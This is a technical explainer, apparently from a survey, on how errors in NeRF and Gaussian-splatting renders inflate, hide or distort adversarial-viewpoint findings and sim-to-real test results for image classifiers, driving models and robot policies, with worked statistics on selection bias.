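The classifier that Athalye and colleagues tested mislabelled almost a third of the renders before any texture was altered. Such errors count towards an attack's success rate, so the error rate on ordinary renders has to be measured first. Suppose a classifier mislabels 30 of 100 ordinary renders of chairs, and 60 of them after an attack. The attack success rate is 60%, but as many as 30 of those errors may have been there before the attack. In that case, the attack caused errors on only 30 of the 70 chairs that the classifier had recognised, or 43%.

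### Driving models on NeRF renders

The most detailed measurements come from self-driving research, where developers want to test cars on renders of real streets. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) compared driving models' outputs on photographs and on matching renders. They took 111 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and fitted each with NeuRAD, a NeRF built for street scenes. They used only daytime scenes without heavy rain, because no neural renderer for driving data could yet reproduce lens flare or water spray. They left the test photographs out of the fit and rendered the scenes from the same camera poses, which lay between those used for fitting. The renders had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 26.50 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 12 levels out of 255.

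Three of the models detect vehicles, pedestrians and other objects in 3D. FCOS3D processes one camera image at a time, while PETR and BEVFormer combine images from several cameras. The fourth, MapTRv2, locates lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings as the car drives, a task called online mapping. All four were trained only on photographs. The main score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses objects or detects objects that aren't there.

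| Model | mAP on photographs | mAP on renders | Relative drop | Detection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 76.6 |
| MapTRv2, overlapping areas | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16% | 71.8 |
| MapTRv2, separate areas | 26.6 | 23.2 | 13% | 67.1 |

MapTRv2 has two rows because the usual nuScenes split puts many of the same streets in both the training and test sets, which inflates the model's score. The last row uses a split with 154 test scenes from areas the model had not trained on.

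PETR and BEVFormer are almost equally accurate on photographs, but BEVFormer scores nearly nine points higher on the renders. Someone who tested them only on renders would conclude that BEVFormer is a much better detector. Both models were tested on the same images, so the performance gap between photographs and renders measured with one model may not hold for another.

Half of the nuScenes detection score (NDS) is mAP, and the other half measures how accurately the model estimates the position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes of the objects it finds. NDS fell by 28% for FCOS3D and 12% for BEVFormer, less than mAP did. Lindström and colleagues conclude from this that the models mainly missed objects or reported false ones, and described the objects they found about as well as before. They expected the smaller drop for mapping, because NeuRAD often renders roads and buildings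 more accurately than moving objects. NeuRAD treats everything that moves as rigid, which is less accurate for pedestrians than for cars.

### Whether the model makes the same mistakes

A detector can have the same accuracy on photographs and renders but make different mistakes on each. For example, if it finds the first eight of ten parked cars in a photograph and the last eight in the render, it scores 80% both times, but its results differ for four of the cars. These differences may have little effect on an average over thousands of images, but an adversarial finding concerns one object in one view, and the detector's result for that object in the render may not hold for the photograph.

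Lindström and colleagues therefore also measured detection agreement. Let $D_I$ be the model's detections on the photographs and $D_R$ its detections on the renders. They compute NDS twice, each time treating one set as if it were the truth, and take the average:

$$\mathrm{DA}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\mathrm{NDS}(D_R\mid D_I)+\mathrm{NDS}(D_I\mid D_R)\bigr]$$

Two detections match if they lie within 2 metres of each other. The score doesn't use human labels, so a car that the model misses in both images does not lower it. Identical detections would score 100. Two real photographs taken a moment apart would probably score somewhat less, and without a score for such a pair, it's hard to say how much of a render's shortfall from 100 comes from rendering.

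The two mapping rows in the table show how accuracy and agreement differ. mAP fell by a smaller percentage on separate areas than on overlapping ones, but agreement was lower. Agreement for the three object detectors declined with distance, so agreement on nearby cars is weak evidence of agreement on cars 40 metres away.

Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, compare objects one at a time. They warn that mAP can mislead as a measure of similarity, because a model may score well on synthetic images that differ from the real ones. Their measure pairs each object in a photograph with the same object in the synthetic image. For each of the two images, it records the overlap between the detector's best box and the correct box, and then averages the absolute differences:

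$$\mathrm{IPD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{IoU}_i^{\text{real}}-\mathrm{IoU}_i^{\text{synth}}\bigr|$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Because the differences are absolute, a rock that the detector finds only in the photograph can't cancel out one that it finds only in the synthetic image. Chen and Negrut applied this measure to images of simulated lunar terrain, made with two conventional models of how surfaces reflect light. With a detector trained on photographs, the average difference was 0.23 for one reflection model and 0.32 for the other, both large given that the maximum is 1.

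### Fine-tuning the model on renders

Developers can also train the model to tolerate renders instead of improving the renders themselves. Lindström and colleagues tried three ways and compared each with a version fine-tuned on photographs alone. The simplest method distorted the training photographs with noise, blur, colour changes and lower resolution. This hardly helped FCOS3D, whose mAP on renders stayed at 13.5, so generic noise and blur evidently don't closely resemble the rendering errors that reduce its accuracy.

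Another version was trained on photographs mixed with renders from NeuRAD, which was fitted to 110 training scenes. The 26,478 renders correspond to 15.7% of the training set. The table shows each score first for the version trained on photographs alone, then for the version trained on both.

| Model | mAP on photographs | mAP on renders | Detection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 → 31.2 | 13.5 → 23.5 | 46.3 → 58.7 |
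| PETR | 38.6 → 35.1 | 20.2 → 29.3 | 55.4 → 70.7 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 → 38.5 | 29.1 → 31.7 | 76.6 → 78.9 |
| MapTRv2, overlapping areas | 64.5 → 64.9 | 54.0 → 56.0 | 71.8 → 74.5 |

Fitting a NeRF to every training scene would take a lot of computation, so the last version used an image-to-image network, trained on pairs of photographs and renders, to add NeRF-like errors to every photograph in the training set. When tested on renders, FCOS3D (24.5), BEVFormer (33.0) and MapTRv2 (56.8) did better with this training than with training on real NeRF images, but PETR (26.1) did worse.

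PETR also fell to 31.4 on photographs. Lindström and colleagues measure every gap from the original model's score on photographs, which gives PETR a gap of 32%. Measured from its own new score, the gap would be only 17%, partly because the model had become worse at recognising real objects. The renders may not be the only reason for PETR's decline on photographs. All three altered versions used a learning rate 2,000 times that of the comparison version, and even the one trained on simple distortions dropped to 34.0.

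Developers who want a simulator may accept slightly worse performance on photographs. In a security test, however, fine-tuning replaces the model under test. If a company's cars run the original BEVFormer, a failure found with the fine-tuned version may not occur in the cars, and a failure of the original may disappear during fine-tuning. A model that has learned to ignore smeared surfaces in renders might also handle a blurred photograph differently. The test would be valid for the cars if the company deployed the fine-tuned version. Otherwise, the tester can use the fine-tuned model only to find candidate failures, and must then try them on the original model with photographs.

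Training on renders can considerably change a model's answers on real data. Zeng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting*, added simulated camera and laser-scanner data to the training set of a delivery vehicle's perception model. The model then detected 68.6% of hanging chains in real recordings, up from 37.0%.

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same remedy to robot-control models, briefly fine-tuning them on simulated demonstrations from other scenes before testing them in Gaussian-splat copies of real rooms. The models' scores in simulation had an average correlation of 0.9 with their scores on real robots. This makes the simulation useful for ranking models, but they could still fail more often in simulation than in reality. For example, success rates of 20%, 40% and 60% in simulation correlate perfectly with rates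 of 40%, 60% and 80% in reality.

### Moving the camera away from the recorded route

The comparisons by Lindström and colleagues described so far all used poses close to the training photographs, where renders are usually best. In a further test, they moved the simulated car 1 or 2 metres sideways. They limited this test to 14 scenes to keep the cameras out of walls and other vehicles, and used only the models fine-tuned with the image-to-image network, which coped best with renders. The model columns give mAP, which for MapTRv2 is measured on the overlapping areas. A lower FID means that the renders as a group are more like the photographs.

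| Images | FID | FCOS3D | PETR | BEVFormer | MapTRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, original position | – | 30.9 | 35.5 | 35.6 | 60.6 |
| Renders, original position | 52.0 | 23.3 | 27.5 | 32.3 | 59.2 |
| Renders, 1 m sideways | 77.0 | 19.9 | 25.4 | 29.6 | 51.5 |
| Renders, 2 m sideways | 95.7 | 16.5 | 22.2 | 26.9 | 39.6 |

BEVFormer's detection agreement fell from 77.4 at the original position to 59.5 after a 2-metre shift. No photographs exist from the shifted positions, so this score compares detections on shifted renders with detections on unshifted photographs, after adjusting the coordinates. Even a perfect render could score below 100, for example if a van hides part of a cyclist from the new position.

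Errors on renders may also come from the unfamiliar situations they show. One car was shifted far enough left that it should have been straddling the edge of the road, but MapTRv2 still drew the edge to the left of the car. Cars rarely drive there in the training data, so the model might have made the same mistake with a photograph.

Rotation had a much larger effect. Turning the cameras by 15 degrees cut the mAP of the MapTRv2 version trained on ordinary renders from 56.0 to 35.3. At 30 degrees it was 19.3, and at 90 degrees 6.8. Yet when Lindström and colleagues inspected the renders, they noticed no deterioration as the angle grew. They then added rotated renders to the training data, and mAP at 90 degrees rose to 35.6 on the same test images. This recovered more than half of the loss without any improvement in the renders.

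Unfamiliar views therefore probably caused much of the drop, although the extra training could also have taught the model to tolerate errors specific to rotated renders. Lindström and colleagues stress that they can't separate the effects of poor image quality and unusual scenes. The same uncertainty applies to a steep view of the rocking chair, which may be both rare in the classifier's training data and badly reconstructed, and only a photograph from that pose can separate the two effects.

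### Which image scores track the model's behaviour

Lindström and colleagues also compared BEVFormer's detection agreement on each driving sequence with four common measures of the renders' image quality: PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID. All four were clearly related to agreement, and LPIPS and FID had the strongest correlations and the fewest outliers. The researchers infer that perceptual similarity affects the model more than pixel-by-pixel accuracy does. Fine-tuning made BEVFormer's agreement less sensitive to poor image quality, so the relationship between image quality and agreement depends on the model.

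The correlation with LPIPS has limited practical use in a robustness test, because anyone who has the matching photograph can run the recognition model on both images and compare the outputs. Lindström and colleagues suggest using FID, which needs no matching photographs, to judge how far a simulated camera can move from the recorded route before agreement gets too low.

Other researchers trust FID less. *FlexDrive* (2025) reports it for views away from the recorded route, but calls it unreliable for judging the detailed quality of renders. *MV2* (2026) tested it on a dataset with real photographs from several vehicles. Ordinary Gaussian splatting had a worse FID than several faster variants, even though its PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS were better. A change of viewpoint alone also raised FID. Comparing real photographs from one vehicle with real photographs from another gave an FID of 102 in one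 pairing and 124 in another, with no rendering involved. Part of the rise from 52.0 to 95.7 in the sideways test may therefore reflect the new camera position.

### Comparing simulated and real drives

Detection scores don't show whether a vehicle would act differently. In *DriveEnv-NeRF*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) compared complete drives. They reconstructed a real road as a NeRF, trained driving agents by trial and error in simulation, and ran them on a small wheeled robot at the real location. An agent succeeded if it reached the end in time without hitting anything or leaving the road. One version trained with constant lighting, and another with lighting that was varied between practice drives by changing the NeRF's appearance embedding. A third trained in a conventional simulator with a hand-built model of the scene.

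| Task | Training images | Success in simulated validation | Success on the real road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | Conventional simulator | 57% | 0% |
| Straight road | NeRF, constant lighting | 19% | 0% |
| Straight road | NeRF, varied lighting | 98% | 80% |
| Right turn | Conventional simulator | 54% | 0% |
| Right turn | NeRF, constant lighting | 95% | 67% |
| Right turn | NeRF, varied lighting | 100% | 83% |

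On both tasks, the NeRF simulation correctly predicted which of its two agents would do better on the real road, but it overestimated every result by 17 to 28 percentage points. The agents from the conventional simulator were validated on that simulator's own images, so their rows don't test the NeRF's predictions.

The driving agents did better on renders than in reality, whereas the models tested by Lindström and colleagues did worse on renders. Much of this difference is probably due to training, since the agents learned from renders and the detectors from photographs. But the wheeled robot also vibrated and its wheels slipped, so some of the real failures may have been unrelated to the images. The samples were also small. Shen and colleagues report ten independent runs per experiment, although rates of 67% and 83% aren't possible with ten drives. If 80% means eight successes in ten, the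 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 44% to 97%.

### Gaussian splatting and newer driving models

More recent studies mostly use Gaussian splatting. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) tested LTF, a driving model that labels the area around the car and plans a route. LTF was trained only on real data. When renders replaced photographs from the same positions, the average overlap between its labels and the correct regions fell from 46.0 to 37.6, while its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. Planning may have suffered less because the planner also receives the car's speed and recent motion, which remain correct when the image is poor.

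On renders from displaced positions, label accuracy was 36.9, almost the same as on the other renders, but the planning score fell to 44.2. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to unfamiliar driving situations, not rendering errors. The steady label accuracy supports this explanation, though they had no photographs from the displaced positions to confirm it. They also discarded badly reconstructed scenes, and they do not claim that their scores predict performance on real roads.

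Zeng and colleagues replayed 50 recorded clips in simulation, once with perception results from the real drive and once with the perception model running on simulated sensor data. When the vehicle was following another, its average sideways drift from the recorded path was 0.03 metres with the real perception results and 0.16 metres with the simulated data. They consider the difference small relative to the average distance driven, 110 metres. In clips where another vehicle cut in, however, the worst tenth drifted sideways by at least 0.99 metres with the simulated data, compared with 0.04 metres with the real perception results, and a metre can matter a great deal within a traffic lane.

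In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) ran one steering model on a 450-metre street in Munich, on Gaussian-splat renders of that street, and on images from CARLA, a conventional driving simulator. The model completed all three runs on the real street and all three on the renders, but never got past 23% of the route in CARLA. Although it completed every run on the renders, the car was outside the intended driving corridor at 67.3% of the recorded positions, by half a metre on average. On the real street it never left the corridor. An attack that pushed the car half a metre sideways on the renders would therefore be hard to distinguish from its normal behaviour there.

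Pedestrians remain difficult to reconstruct because their limbs move. *Zero-shot Instance-decomposed 3D Gaussian Splatting using a Parametric Body Model for Pedestrians* (Rafidashti, Fatemi and Hammarstrand, 2026) attaches the Gaussians to a jointed model of the human body. Pretrained models that detect people and estimate their posture showed a smaller performance gap on these renders than on those from methods that treat pedestrians as rigid or let them deform freely.

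These results show that better reconstructions can reduce the gap, but they don't show that it has narrowed much overall since 2024. None of the newer studies repeats the test by Lindström and colleagues with the same models and photographs. The closest comparison is LTF's 18% drop in label accuracy, which is between the mAP drops of MapTRv2 (16% on overlapping areas) and BEVFormer (24%), although label accuracy and mAP measure different things. Planning seems to degrade less than perception, at least near the recorded route.

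Few studies trace an image error through to a changed test result. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the differences between simulated and real driving. Only 61 reported measurements in more than one of four categories: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Those 61 don't necessarily establish which differences in the images caused a vehicle to pass or fail.

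## How rendering error creates, hides or changes an adversarial finding

A search over renders might find that a classifier mistakes the rocking chair for a ladder when the camera looks down on it from behind. A photograph from the same pose shows whether this holds for the real chair. The classifier can be right or wrong on each image, so every pose has one of four outcomes. The letters in the table stand for the number of poses with each outcome.

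| | Classifier fails on the photograph | Classifier is right on the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier fails on the render** | Confirmed failure ($a$) | False finding ($b$) |
| **Classifier is right on the render** | Missed failure ($c$) | No failure ($d$) |

With $n$ poses in total, the attack success rate is $(a+b)/n$ on renders and $(a+c)/n$ on photographs, so the two rates differ by

$$\frac{a+b}{n}-\frac{a+c}{n}=\frac{b-c}{n}$$

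False findings raise the reported failure rate and missed failures lower it, so the two errors can cancel out. If 100 poses produce ten of each, the reported rate equals the true rate even though 20 of the results are wrong.

Separate success rates for renders and original objects only limit the possible numbers of false findings, where the attack works only on the render, and missed failures, where it works only on the original. In *ViewFool*, Dong and colleagues report 98% success on NeRF renders of 100 objects and 91% on images of the original objects, which were themselves digital models. The attack failed on only two renders, so there were at most two missed failures and between seven and nine false findings. One false finding was a street sign that the classifier labelled "spatula" on the NeRF render but correctly on the original. When the camera could move but not turn, the rates were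 67% and 46%, which fit anything from 21 false findings and no missed failures to 54 false findings and 33 missed failures.

Pairing each render with a photograph shows whether a classifier behaves the same way on the real object. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) did this in *3DB* with conventional 3D models of real objects. They had adjusted the models' surfaces by hand to make them more realistic. For each object they chose five renders that a ResNet-18 classifier got wrong and five that it got right, recreated the scenes in a real room, and photographed them. In 85% of the pairs, the classifier was either right on both images or wrong on both. Because they also photographed the scenes it had classified correctly, they could detect failures that the renders had hidden as well as failures that occurred only in the renders. The agreement rate could be higher or lower in an ordinary search,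 which doesn't produce equal numbers of successes and failures. Agreement was better for simple, non-metallic objects such as a bowl and a sandal than for a hammer and a drill.

### How large rendering errors are

Attacks that alter an image's pixels directly often limit the change to 8 levels out of 255 for each pixel value. To compare a render with this limit, convert its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) into a root-mean-square error:

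$$e=255\times 10^{-\mathrm{PSNR}/20}$$

At 30 decibels, which is better than Gaussian splatting's average on real scenes, $e$ is about 8, so the render differs from the photograph by about as much as a typical adversarial image differs from its original. However, the attack changes no pixel value by more than 8, while for the render 8 is only a kind of average, and a few pixels may be wrong by 50 levels and most by almost nothing.

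The 100 NeRFs in *ViewFool* had peak signal-to-noise ratios from 24.3 decibels, for a typewriter keyboard, to 43.3, for a letter opener. These correspond to root-mean-square errors of about 15.5 and 1.7 levels on a 0–255 scale. Twenty of the NeRFs were below 30 decibels.

These figures may understate the error on the objects, because the backgrounds were plain white and a NeRF can reproduce plain white almost perfectly. If the object fills a fraction $q$ of the image and the background has no error, the error on the object is

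$$e_{\text{object}}=\frac{e}{\sqrt{q}}$$

An object that fills a quarter of the image has twice the average error, so a render with a PSNR of 30 decibels would be wrong by about 16 levels on the object, equivalent to a PSNR of 24 decibels. If the typewriter keyboard filled a quarter of its images, its error would be about 31 levels.

The background can change which method scores best. *AIM 2024 Sparse Neural Rendering Challenge* (Nazarczuk, Catley-Chandar and colleagues, 2024) compared reconstructions made from only three photographs per scene. The winning team scored 18.67 decibels on the objects and the runner-up 18.30, but on whole images the runner-up was ahead, by 18.18 to 17.98. The winner scored lower on whole images than on objects, so a badly reconstructed background can also make the object's reconstruction seem worse than it is.

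Other benchmarks have also had to correct for the background. *NVS-HO* (2026), a benchmark of handheld objects, scores object and background separately and adjusts for background colour, because some methods fill the background with white and others with black or grey. *4DGS360* (2026) used CLIP, a trained network that compares the content of images, but found its scores ineffective when large parts of both images were white, so it cropped the images to a box around the object before comparing them.

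PSNR can exaggerate an error. *View Synthesis with Sculpted Neural Points* (2022) shows that a slight error in camera pose shifts the render and lowers its PSNR, even though the image still looks right and LPIPS, a perceptual score, hardly changes. A small shift is probably less harmful to a classifier than the same squared error concentrated in a false bar across a chair's back, although the study did not test classifiers.

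### Why errors of the same size have different effects

A small error changes the classifier's loss by approximately

$$\Delta L\approx \mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{e}=\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert\cos\theta$$

Here $\mathbf{e}$ is the vector of errors in the pixel values, $\mathbf{g}$ is the vector of how strongly the loss depends on each value, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. An attacker who can alter every pixel chooses $\mathbf{e}$ to point along $\mathbf{g}$, so that $\cos\theta=1$. For random noise, $\cos\theta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, so random noise of the same size as the attacker's change has about 1/388 of the effect on the loss.

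*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example of a linear classifier with 2,500 input values that tolerated random noise at least 15 times larger than the adversarial noise that changed its answer. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) found a similar pattern in experiments on standard image datasets. Random perturbations changed a label only after many attempts, and only when they were much larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation.

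Rendering errors probably fall between these extremes. Blur and floaters change neighbouring pixels together, in patterns that may resemble the features a classifier uses. In the driving tests by Lindström and colleagues, rendering errors also seemed to differ from generic distortions.

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) studies an intermediate case, in which the attacker can only combine $m$ randomly chosen directions. For a linear classifier, the largest possible effect is then about $\sqrt{m/d}$ times the unrestricted effect. A search over camera poses is loosely similar, because it can't create arbitrary errors but can select among the reconstruction's existing errors by moving the camera. Dong and colleagues describe the difference between render and photograph as a kind of adversarial noise. This description fits best after a search, which favours renders whose errors happen to raise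 the loss.

### How a search selects rendering errors

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same problem in decision-making. If someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are all worth zero. If each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average.

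For a search over renders, let $\ell$ be the classifier's loss on the photograph from a given pose, and let $\varepsilon$ be the amount that rendering error adds to it. The search sees only the render's loss, $s=\ell+\varepsilon$. Suppose that across poses $\ell$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that $\varepsilon$ is normal and independent of $\ell$, with mean 0 and variance 0.25. Then $s$ has variance 1.25. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best of 1,000 renders has an average loss of

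$$\sqrt{1.25}\times 3.24\approx 3.62$$

Real loss accounts for $1/1.25$, or 80%, of the variance in $s$, so on average it makes up 80% of any given score:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid s=3.62]=0.8\times 3.62\approx 2.90$$

The other 0.72 is rendering error. The error averages zero over all poses, but the selected pose tends to be one where it raised the loss.

Now suppose the classifier fails whenever the loss exceeds 3.2. It fails on the best render, whose loss is 3.62. The loss on the matching photograph averages 2.90, with a variance of $0.25/1.25=0.2$ and thus a standard deviation of 0.447, so the chance that it exceeds 3.2 is

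$$P(\ell>3.2\mid s=3.62)=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{3.2-2.90}{0.447}\right)\approx 0.25$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. About three times in four, the classifier would recognise the real object. The 25% applies to a render that scores exactly 3.62. Averaged over many searches, whose best scores vary, the figure is about 28%.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a general formula for this excess. They studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best on a small test. If $h^2$ is the real share of the variance, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the measured scores and $\kappa_K$ the average highest value among $K$ standard normal draws, the winner's score is too high by an average of

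$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

With 1,000 views this gives 0.72, as above. The value rises slowly with the number of views searched, from 0.56 for 100 to 0.86 for 10,000. It depends much more on the size of the rendering error, as the table shows for 1,000 views and a threshold of 3.2.

| Variance of rendering error | Loss on the best render | Average loss on its photograph | Chance that the classifier fails on the photograph |
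|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 25% |
| 1.00 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 10% |

As the error grows, the best render looks more damaging while the photograph becomes less so.

The same assumptions give counts for the table of four outcomes. Among 100,000 poses chosen at random, with a rendering-error variance of 0.25, the classifier would fail on 210 renders and 69 photographs, including 47 poses where it would fail on both. The other 163 failures on renders would be false findings, and the other 22 failures on photographs would be missed. The failure rate on renders is about three times the rate on photographs, even though errors are as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. This is because failures are rare, so far more poses lie just below the failure threshold than just above it. If the classifier failed on most photographs, the same errors would cause more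 missed failures than false findings.

In this example, only 22% of failing renders correspond to real failures, but the share rises with the score. The search is therefore a sensible way to choose which poses to photograph, though its highest score is a poor estimate of the loss on the real object.

The variances and the threshold are illustrative, not measurements of any NeRF, and each assumption could fail. Hu and Tang found that the normal formula overstated the winner's reliability where the true effects had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were more common than in a normal distribution. Rendering errors could cause a similar problem if most poses have almost none but a few have a floater right across the object. Neighbouring poses also share most of their errors, so 1,000 of them provide fewer than 1,000 independent chances. An error that raises the loss equally at every pose,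 as a uniform tint might, increases the reported loss but doesn't affect which pose wins.

The least realistic assumption is probably that errors are equally large everywhere. Suppose that 900 views lie close to the photographs, with an error variance of 0.05, that 100 lie far away, with a variance of 1, and that real losses have the same distribution in both groups. The highest render loss averages 3.29 in the near group and 3.55 in the far group, so the search will often return a far view. But a real photograph taken from the view with the highest render loss would have an average loss of 3.13 in the near group and only 1.77 in the far group. If far views are also harder for the classifier, as steep views of a chair may be, more of the far findings would be genuine.

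Dong and colleagues try to reduce the problem by looking for a range of poses that all cause failures. They argue that rendering error is unlikely to mislead the classifier consistently across many views unless something has optimised it to do so. Averaging does remove errors that change from pose to pose. But if the errors at $m$ poses each have variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, the variance of their average is

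$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With $\rho=0.5$ and 50 poses, averaging removes only about half of the variance. A misplaced chair leg stays misplaced throughout the range, and the search can select a range where that error helps the attack.

*ViewFool*'s illustrated examples are consistent with a selection effect, though seven examples chosen for a figure are weak evidence. In five of the seven, the classifier gave the same wrong label to the NeRF render and to the image of the original object, but in four of those five it was less confident about the original. For "hatchet", its confidence fell from 81% on the render to 31% on the original.

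Checking the chosen view with another model does not fully solve the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani and Bastani, 2026) shows that evaluations that use a fitted model to predict a new policy's benefits can report large, spurious benefits, even when the model is accurate and the policy is chosen and evaluated on separate data. This is only an analogy for renders, but the same risk seems likely. Two NeRFs fitted to different halves of the photographs could both be wrong about a side of the chair that appears in neither half.

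### Failures that a search can miss

A search can't examine a surface that nobody photographed, such as the underside of the chair's seat. In the robot tests by Jain and colleagues, a generative model supplied the unseen parts of each object, so any test of those parts used invented surfaces. Image scores may not reveal the problem. *Monocular Dynamic View Synthesis* (2022) proposes scoring only the regions that the training images showed adequately. This makes comparisons between reconstruction methods fairer, but the score then doesn't measure errors in the other regions.

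A reconstruction can lose fine detail even on a surface that appears in many photographs. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that standard Gaussian splatting is designed for a realistic overall appearance and may not preserve the fine patterns an attack depends on. If someone put an adversarial sticker on the real chair and then reconstructed it, the classifier might recognise the chair in the render but fail on the real one. An ordinary woven seat could cause the same kind of missed failure, though this is an inference that *AdvScene* did not measure.

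Limiting the camera poses in a search can hide failures outside those limits. *ViewFool* used training images of its digital objects taken only from the upper hemisphere, and it kept the camera within set ranges during the search so that people could still recognise the object. These choices are reasonable, but the resulting success rate doesn't cover every view of the object. Similarly, restricting a search to well-photographed poses should produce fewer false findings, but it can't find failures at other poses.

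Rendering error can also make a difficult view look easy. In the example with 100,000 poses, 22 of the 69 real failures, or about a third, did not appear in the renders. The share of hidden failures is hard to estimate in practice because researchers usually photograph only the poses where the search found a failure. Leclerc and colleagues avoided this problem by photographing successes too.

### Real failures with the wrong explanation

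Even when the classifier fails on a render from an unusual angle, the angle may not be the cause. Let $v_0$ be an ordinary pose and $v$ the unusual one, and let $L_I$ and $L_R$ be the classifier's losses on a photograph and a render. The increase in loss that the search reports has two parts:

$$L_R(v)-L_I(v_0)=\underbrace{L_I(v)-L_I(v_0)}_{\text{viewpoint}}+\underbrace{L_R(v)-L_I(v)}_{\text{rendering}}$$

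Rendering error can account for a large part of a classifier's failures, even in easy views. Leclerc and colleagues rendered 16 objects in simple poses on a white background. ResNet-18 recognised the bowl in 17.5% of its renders, compared with 84% of ImageNet's bowl photographs, and the mug in 13.4%, compared with 42%. The photographs show other bowls and mugs in other settings, so the difference isn't purely rendering error. Still, the classifier usually fails on easy views of this bowl, so steepness doesn't adequately explain a failure on a steep view.

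A similar mistake can make an altered texture look more effective than it is. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial textures in a game engine under varied weather and camera movements. In 14 of the 100 test configurations, the detector missed the object even without an attack.

Phute and colleagues also criticise tests that render a plain green patch and paste the adversarial pattern over it afterwards. If the program misplaces the patch's corners by a couple of pixels, the pattern can look very different from one frame to the next, whereas a real sticker would not. They say this inconsistency leads testers to overestimate an attack's strength.

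Sometimes the classifier mislabels both the NeRF render and the original, but gives them different labels. In *ViewFool*, it labelled the render of a forklift "rocking chair" and the original "folding chair". In a test with physical objects, it labelled the render of a warplane "pinwheel", while its labels for photographs from nearby poses included "chime", "go-kart" and "mower". Even if any wrong label counts as a successful attack, an explanation of why the warplane looks like a pinwheel may apply only to the render.

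### Misleading comparisons between models

Rendering error can also make one model look much better than another, as it did with the driving models PETR and BEVFormer. Jain and colleagues had a similar problem with robot-control models. Before they fine-tuned the models on simulated images, scores in simulation correlated too weakly with real-world scores to rank the models accurately.

Replacing one part of a real test at a time showed that the problem came from the images. Performance did not fall with real camera images and simulated robot movements, but it fell by about 25% across three tasks when the real robot moved and the model received rendered images.

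To measure wrong rankings, Jain and colleagues use the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). With $R_i$ as model $i$'s real score and $S_i$ as its score in simulation,

$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;\lvert R_i-R_j\rvert\cdot\mathbf{1}\bigl[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\bigr]$$

The last factor is 1 if simulation puts models $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each model, the formula takes the largest difference in real success rate among its misordered pairs, then averages these values over all models. For example, if two models succeed 60% and 50% of the time in reality but simulation reverses their order, the MMRV is 0.10.

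A large performance gap between simulation and reality doesn't always change how control models rank. In *DREAM* (2026), robots succeeded 7 to 14 percentage points less often in reconstructed scenes than in reality, with one exception, yet the ranking was correct on both tasks and the MMRV was zero. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because *DREAM* ranked only three types of control model. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) also found that simulation could follow the correct trend when its success rates were wrong. In a toy-packing task, one model's success peaked after 5,000 training steps and had dropped by step 7,000, both in simulation and on the real robot.

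None of these robot studies used an attack. An attack could make rankings less reliable because it selects rendering errors separately for each model. As a calculated example, suppose two classifiers have the same distribution of real losses, but rendering error has a variance of 0.25 for one and 1.00 for the other. After 1,000 views, the worst render gives the first a loss of 3.62 and the second a loss of 4.58, so the second looks less robust. On photographs from the same poses, their average losses would be 2.90 and 2.29, which reverses the order. In *ViewFool*, the attack misled ResNet-50 more often than ViT-B/16, by six percentage points on NeRF renders and three on the original objects.

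## Adversarial viewpoints: what ViewFool tested and found

ViewFool searches a NeRF of an unaltered object for a range of camera poses at which an image classifier fails, rather than the single worst pose. Dong and colleagues checked their findings against images of the original digital objects and phone videos of real ones. Most of the failures also occurred in these images and videos, but it is less clear how much using a range of poses contributed to this.

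### How the search works

The program first fits a NeRF to images of the object and then leaves it unchanged. Six numbers describe the camera's pose:

$$v=[\psi,\theta,\phi,\Delta_x,\Delta_y,\Delta_z]$$

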